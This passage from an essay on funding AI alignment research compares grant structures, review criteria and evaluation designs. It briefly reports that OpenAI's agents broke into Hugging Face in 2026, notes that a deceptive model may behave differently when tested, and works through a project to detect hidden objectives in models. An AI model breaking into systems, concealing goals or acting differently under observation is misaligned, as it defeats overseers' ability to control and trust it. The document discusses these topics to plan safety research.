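Nadeau said that his figure didn't settle the matter, and he was right. It shows that ambitious researchers can get money, but not whether they have a harder time getting it than others. Suppose 20 ambitious teams and 20 cautious ones apply with equally good proposals. If the funder supports 5 of the ambitious teams and 15 of the cautious ones, it discourages ambition even if the 5 grants are very large. Nobody has published the rejected applications needed for this comparison. His definition of ambition also covers only mathematical work by people who already know the field's literature.

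Another commenter argued that only a few dozen people can properly assess the most unusual proposals, and that most of them are busy and prefer their own approaches. The commenter had never been present for such a funding decision. Asked a similar question, Braun said that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than they are asked to. If so, funders could improve their judgement fairly easily by asking these researchers for more reviews.

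Some participants doubted that ambition was a good target. Adam Shai, a co-founder of the research organisation Simplex, thought it reasonable for ambitious work to face a higher bar, because it is harder to do well and the people most drawn to it often have little experience. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that trying to be ambitious can make researchers ignore interesting results they don't yet know how to scale up. Jacob Pfau, one of Resolution's founders, pointed out that the typical AI safety researcher is probably new and may learn more from narrow projects with quick feedback.

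The disagreement is partly about what funding can change. Aghion and colleagues relied on evidence that biologists give up roughly 20–30% of their pay for scientific freedom. If the pay gap in AI safety is anywhere near tenfold, many people will choose companies over even very tolerant grants. Resolution's higher salaries address this problem more directly than a new call for ambitious proposals, although Resolution can't match the shares that companies offer.

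### Written criteria and private judgement

Applicants have also complained that they can't tell what funders want. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, closed in 2025 after several AI safety funders declined to support it. Its director, who had spent five years running funding competitions for homelessness services, argued that the funders should have used written scoring rules instead of relying on intuition. In those competitions, a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and everyone could see the final scores.

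The criticism is partly fair. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's record and the plan's cost-effectiveness. Its rejection email gave reasons, such as doubts about the group's political skills, but no scores. Longview Philanthropy said only that it had found more promising opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection, explaining that it had too many applications to give feedback.

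One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no well-functioning fund uses formal criteria, and that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles. The first claim is wrong, since the Alignment Project judged every application on the same five criteria. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would try to raise whatever numbers funders measured, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this concern. The number of apartments a charity provides is a good measure of what its funder wants, but nobody has an equally good measure for alignment research.

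A third grantmaker once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. If one project is really twice as good as another, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, the better project would get the higher estimate only about two times in three. The estimates would be better than chance, but they would look more precise than they are.

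The director had a strong interest in the dispute because he had lost funding, and his complaint concerned advocacy rather than technical research. He proposed letting grantmakers overrule the scores if they wrote down why, which is milder than a mechanical formula. ARPA-E's directors work in a similar way, and their departures from reviewers' scores didn't noticeably reduce early output.

Written scores would also help evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers already rate applications from −5 to +5, and the fund has supported those whose average score passes a threshold, which it raised over time from around 2 to 2.9. With enough applications near the threshold, an evaluator could compare applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly missed, as Howell and colleagues did for the Air Force. The fund would have to share its records, and its managers would have to avoid raising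 scores to get favourites past the threshold. Even with 200 applicants on each side, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time.

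## Applying the evidence to alignment research

AI safety's record is too short to show which funding structures work, so funders have to rely on findings from other fields. Those findings are reliable for AI safety only if the conditions behind them also hold there. At least six of those conditions hold only partly or not at all.

### Short deadlines

AI agents could now shorten part of the tobacco centres' three-year slow start by writing much of the software for shared services, but people still have to agree on goals, methods and vocabulary. A team that has worked together before has already done most of this, so the slow start is a much stronger reason against founding a new centre for an urgent problem than against funding an existing team.

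A deadline also changes how much exploration is worth. In Manso's illustrative numbers, trying the new method lowers expected successes by 0.2 in the first period and raises them by 0.06 in each later one. If a period lasts six months, a team with 18 months loses 0.2 and gains only 0.12, so it does better with the conventional method. If two teams share what they learn, one can explore for both, and together they gain 0.24, which exceeds the 0.2 lost. Urgency therefore makes it more valuable to connect teams, as long as connecting them is quick. A monthly call about which methods have failed might be enough.

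Long grants also carry a new risk that AI will complete the funded task early. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that AI agents finished the job in 11 days. The Hughes investigators' long appointments would have been less vulnerable to this because they paid for a person rather than a particular task.

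### Access to models

The Hughes and Air Force studies suggest that researchers do well when they can choose their own approach, but this freedom is worth less to people who can't get what they need to use it. A biologist with enough money can buy most equipment. Alignment researchers can buy computing time, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered grants ranging from quick funding for model credits to seed money for new organisations, but an ordinary grant can't buy access to the internals of a company's best model.

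An outside evaluation can depend on the company for both model access and permission to publish. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. All its access was through an online interface, which wouldn't be enough for a method that reads a model's internal activity. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication.

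A project that needs access is worth little without it, so access resembles a component in Kremer's model. A funder, program manager or large institute can negotiate access once for many teams, while holders of separate grants must each persuade a company. This argument for central organisation hardly arises in the biomedical evidence.

### Weak tests and little checking

Most alignment problems have no answer key like the one TrojAI's testers had. Alignment researchers also face the difficulty of having to show that something will not happen, as Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*.

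Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate p that fits this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. A model that has a million conversations a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Even this limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a deceptive model might not.

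Navaie also looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 28%. This was a pilot in which one person classified all the papers. The test was also harsh, because a new paper comes out before anyone has had time to replicate it. Searching for later attempts to repeat each result would be fairer. Still, outside audits can happen before publication, and the pilot suggests they are uncommon.

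In drug research, tightly connected scientific communities produced less replicable claims. This finding may matter more in alignment, because shared mistakes last longer if few people check results.

Some methods need testing on people, for example to see whether an explanation helps an operator notice a model's mistake. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Those with a technical focus tended to value research on people less and collaborate less across disciplines. Respondents also lacked time, money and access to participants. Most respondents came from academia, so company researchers may differ. A funder could pay for a shared pool of participants, but it would probably also need to put a psychologist on the research team from the start.

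### Companies that fund research on their own products

SEMATECH's members paid for research on machines they bought from other firms, so learning about problems with a machine saved them money. An AI company that funds safety research may learn about problems with its own product, which could delay a release and help a rival. Members' willingness to keep paying was decent evidence that SEMATECH was useful, but continued funding for AI safety research might only show that the research hadn't embarrassed anyone. Rivalry, which may have weakened some Japanese consortia, gives companies another reason to withhold details.

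Core funding from elsewhere can protect researchers from this pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but an investigator with that much core funding can afford to lose a client. The Hughes study is about the creative benefits of secure funding, but in AI safety the independence it allows may matter just as much.

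### Donors who hold AI shares

Some AI safety donors will soon depend on the share prices of companies their grantees are investigating, unlike the funders in the stronger studies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth an estimated $156 billion at $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, but according to the company's filing, those pledges aren't legally binding.

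Only some of this money will go to AI safety. How much is unknown, and it won't all arrive at once. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is truer of future grants than of past ones. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from a Facebook fortune, but Berger's forecast of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving, for all causes, assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

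A falling share price could undo the main benefit of long-term funding. Suppose a donor promises an institute $20 million a year for five years, holds $120 million in AI shares and sells them only as each payment falls due. If the shares halve in value after the first payment, the remaining $100 million becomes $50 million, and the institute runs out of money halfway through its fourth year. The donor could prevent this by selling $100 million of shares at the start, but would miss any later gains on them.

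Having several funders helps only if their wealth doesn't fall at the same time. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. Their money comes largely from people who made fortunes at Facebook, Google and Skype. Relying on these funders is safer than relying on three groups of Anthropic employees, but a general fall in technology shares could still hurt all three funders.

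### AI agents as research labour

AI agents now do work that used to need large teams, which could make coordination much easier. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days. One researcher directed them, mostly with short instructions about which theorem to finish next.

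Lean makes it easy to combine work because it checks proofs automatically, so an agent can build on another agent's theorem without inspecting the proof. Most research has no such checker. If a system has 20 parts and each has an independent 10% chance of a hidden fault, the chance that all of them are sound is only 12% (0.9²⁰), so somebody has to examine every part.

But Lean alone wasn't enough. In their first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The tree showed agents which statements still needed a proof and what each one depended on.

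Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. But Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the agents had a shared database, a lead agent to assign tasks and an automatic grader. They also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project, so the earlier work had largely settled which pieces the proof needed.

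The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, took more people. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version, and resolved 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, four of them core, which is still a small team for such a large job.

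Both projects had a published proof to follow, which open-ended research lacks. MINT's newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project, CRUX, in which agents wrote papers on researchers' own unpublished questions, and those researchers rejected the papers. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research, and a second model failed in the same ways. The researchers may have favoured their own approaches, although they recorded their predictions in advance. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents could measure whether each change helped, yet no run produced a fundamentally new method.

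So easy coordination requires both a reliable check and somebody who knows which pieces the result needs. With both, as in the proofs, a few people can direct a very large amount of work. With only a check, agents can search quickly but tend to stay close to known methods. Without a reliable check, agents can still save time by converting data, writing software and rerunning experiments, but people have to judge the results, and they have more to judge when agents produce them faster.

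Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each treats the others as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. This makes them better suited to coordinated teams than to integrated ones. These limits may change soon, so a funder shouldn't base a five-year plan on them.

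### Matching structures to tasks

The table gives a starting point for five common tasks in alignment research.

| Task | Structure to try first | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory theory | Long grants to people, or core funding | Early failures are common, and nobody can specify the product yet | The Hughes investigators also had bigger budgets |
| Shared tests and datasets | A focused research organisation or a salaried testing group | Many teams can use one test, but maintaining it earns little academic credit | New models may make the test obsolete |
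| A method built from several parts | A managed program or an existing institute | Someone can fill gaps and change one part to suit another | Nobody has measured integration under both |
| Replication | Contracts with outside teams, paid whatever they find | Teams that share methods tend to share mistakes | Companies may refuse access |
| Breadth | Many separate grants on open topics | Rival approaches don't have to fit together | Applicants may all follow the same fashion |

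The hardest decision is when to move a problem from separate grants to a managed program. A program whose manager misidentifies the parts of a solution can do worse than separate grants, so a funder could first ask five researchers from different organisations to list those parts independently. If the lists mostly match, a program has a reasonable chance. If they don't, it's probably too early for one, and the money would be better spent on more theory. The researchers might all share a mistaken view, so agreement is only moderate evidence that they have identified the right parts.

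Replication is probably the most underfunded of the five tasks. Suppose a funder has ten promising methods, of which four work, and fully developing each one costs $2 million. Developing all ten costs $20 million, or $5 million per working method. Suppose also that a $200,000 replication catches 80% of the methods that don't work and wrongly rejects 10% of those that do. The funder then spends $2 million on replications and about $9.6 million on developing the methods that pass, and gets 3.6 working methods on average, at about $3.2 million each. AI agents should make these replications cheaper, but rerunning the original code would repeat any mistake in the design, so a useful replication needs a different team to build its own test.

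Funders can also combine structures. A funder that wants breadth can give separate grants and pay one group to run a common test like TrojAI's, provided the problem has known correct answers to score against.

### An example: hidden objectives in 18 months

Suppose a funder has $12 million and wants a method for detecting hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues but conceals. The funder wants the method tested on a frontier model within 18 months. The project needs a detector, access to a frontier model, and a set of test models in which researchers have planted objectives, so that they know the right answers.

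If the detector and the test set each have a 60% chance of success, and a company grants access half the time, the project gets everything it needs only 18% of the time. Funding two independent teams for the detector and two for the test set raises this to 35%. If a company also signs an access agreement before the funder spends anything else, the chance rises to 71%. The funder should settle access first, whichever structure it chooses.

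**Dispersed grants.** Schmidt Sciences has run a similar call, which the funder listing *Funding* (2026) describes as a pilot program offering $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. With grants of that size, $12 million would pay for 12 to 40 projects. If selection took six months, the teams would have a year to work and would probably produce several interesting detectors. The most likely failure is that each team would test its detector on different small models, so nobody could tell which detector to try on the frontier model. Explainable AI's teams produced results that couldn't be compared, even though they had a program manager. This evidence is fairly direct, since both cases involve separate teams developing ways to understand AI models.

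**A consortium** of three AI companies and five universities could bring frontier models and varied expertise. The most likely failure is that the partners spend most of the 18 months negotiating, and then the companies offer older models and keep their best staff on other work. Europe's networks of excellence had similar trouble getting partners to commit people and give up control, and the NSF surveys linked having more universities to weaker coordination. But the networks were trying to merge institutions permanently, which is much harder than agreeing on one test, so the consortium would probably have less trouble than they did.

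**A managed program.** A manager could fund two groups to build test models and four to build detectors, compare the detectors after six months, and move money to the best ones. The most likely failure is that a detector finds the planted objectives but misses those that arise naturally. TrojAI's best detectors for large language models also struggled with trojans that worked less reliably, and that result is the most relevant evidence for any of the four options. An ARPA-E director can spend half of a three-year term designing a program, which would use up the whole 18 months, so the funder would need a manager who already knows the field and has a plan.

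A new institute's most likely failure would be starting too slowly, as the tobacco centres did. An existing institute, or a new one whose founders have already worked together, such as Resolution, could begin much sooner. Its most likely failure would be that its researchers share a wrong idea of what a hidden objective looks like and nobody inside challenges it. The evidence for this second risk is indirect, since it comes from published claims about drugs and genes.

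The managed program looks like the best choice here, with an existing institute as one of its teams. The manager should set aside perhaps $1.5 million for outsiders to plant objectives using methods that the detector teams haven't seen. If no company will grant access, the funder should drop the frontier test and fund separate projects on models that anyone can download, because central management would then add much less.

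Even a successful project would leave some uncertainty. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the frontier model has a hidden objective, and the detector catches 80% of planted objectives with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it catches natural objectives at the same rate and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it catches only 40% of natural objectives, the chance falls to about 7%. Tests on planted objectives can't show which figure is right, so the funder should ask for both calculations before anyone uses a clean result to justify releasing a model.

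### Testing the funding structures

Funders could learn much more about these choices without running a large experiment. The easiest step is to choose among borderline proposals by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers would show what a grant adds for projects of that quality.

The main difficulty is sample size. If 30% of the losers and 50% of the winners eventually produce something useful, an evaluator would need about 93 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals, of which perhaps 40 were borderline. Reaching the required sample would take nearly five rounds of that size, so several funders would have to use the same rules and combine their results.

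To compare funding structures, funders would have to randomise whole topics rather than individual proposals, because a program or consortium connects many projects. They could choose eight topics of similar difficulty, give each $3 million, and draw lots to assign four to a program manager and four to separate grants. There are 70 possible assignments, so if the structure made no difference, all four managed topics would beat all four others, or the reverse, only about 3% of the time (2/70). With six topics split three and three, this would happen 10% of the time.

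Eight topics would cost $24 million, less than the Alignment Project's budget. The experiment would detect only a large and consistent difference, and it couldn't include something as big as Resolution. But funders could pay an existing institute to work on two or three similar topics and have the same raters judge its results, though that comparison would be weaker evidence.

After two years, outside experts would rate each topic's main outputs without knowing how it was funded. To rate integration, they would judge whether separate projects could have produced the result, and what would stop working without one team's contribution. To measure use, evaluators would ask the reported adopters what they did with the result, then give the raters those answers with the names removed. A company that runs a detector before every release should count for much more than one that downloaded it once.

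Two experts should rate each output separately. Their agreement beyond chance is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agree 85% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, κ is about 0.63. Navaie reports a κ of 0.79 for a different set of criteria applied to eight alignment papers, which suggests that experts can rate such work fairly consistently. Some raters will recognise a project even with the names removed, so evaluators should ask all raters to guess each project's funding structure. If they guess much better than chance, the ratings may partly reflect their opinions about programs and grants.

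The funders should publish the rating criteria before the draw, so that nobody can choose a favourable measure afterwards. They should also repeat the ratings after five years, since an evaluation after two years would have missed the Hughes investigators' entire advantage.
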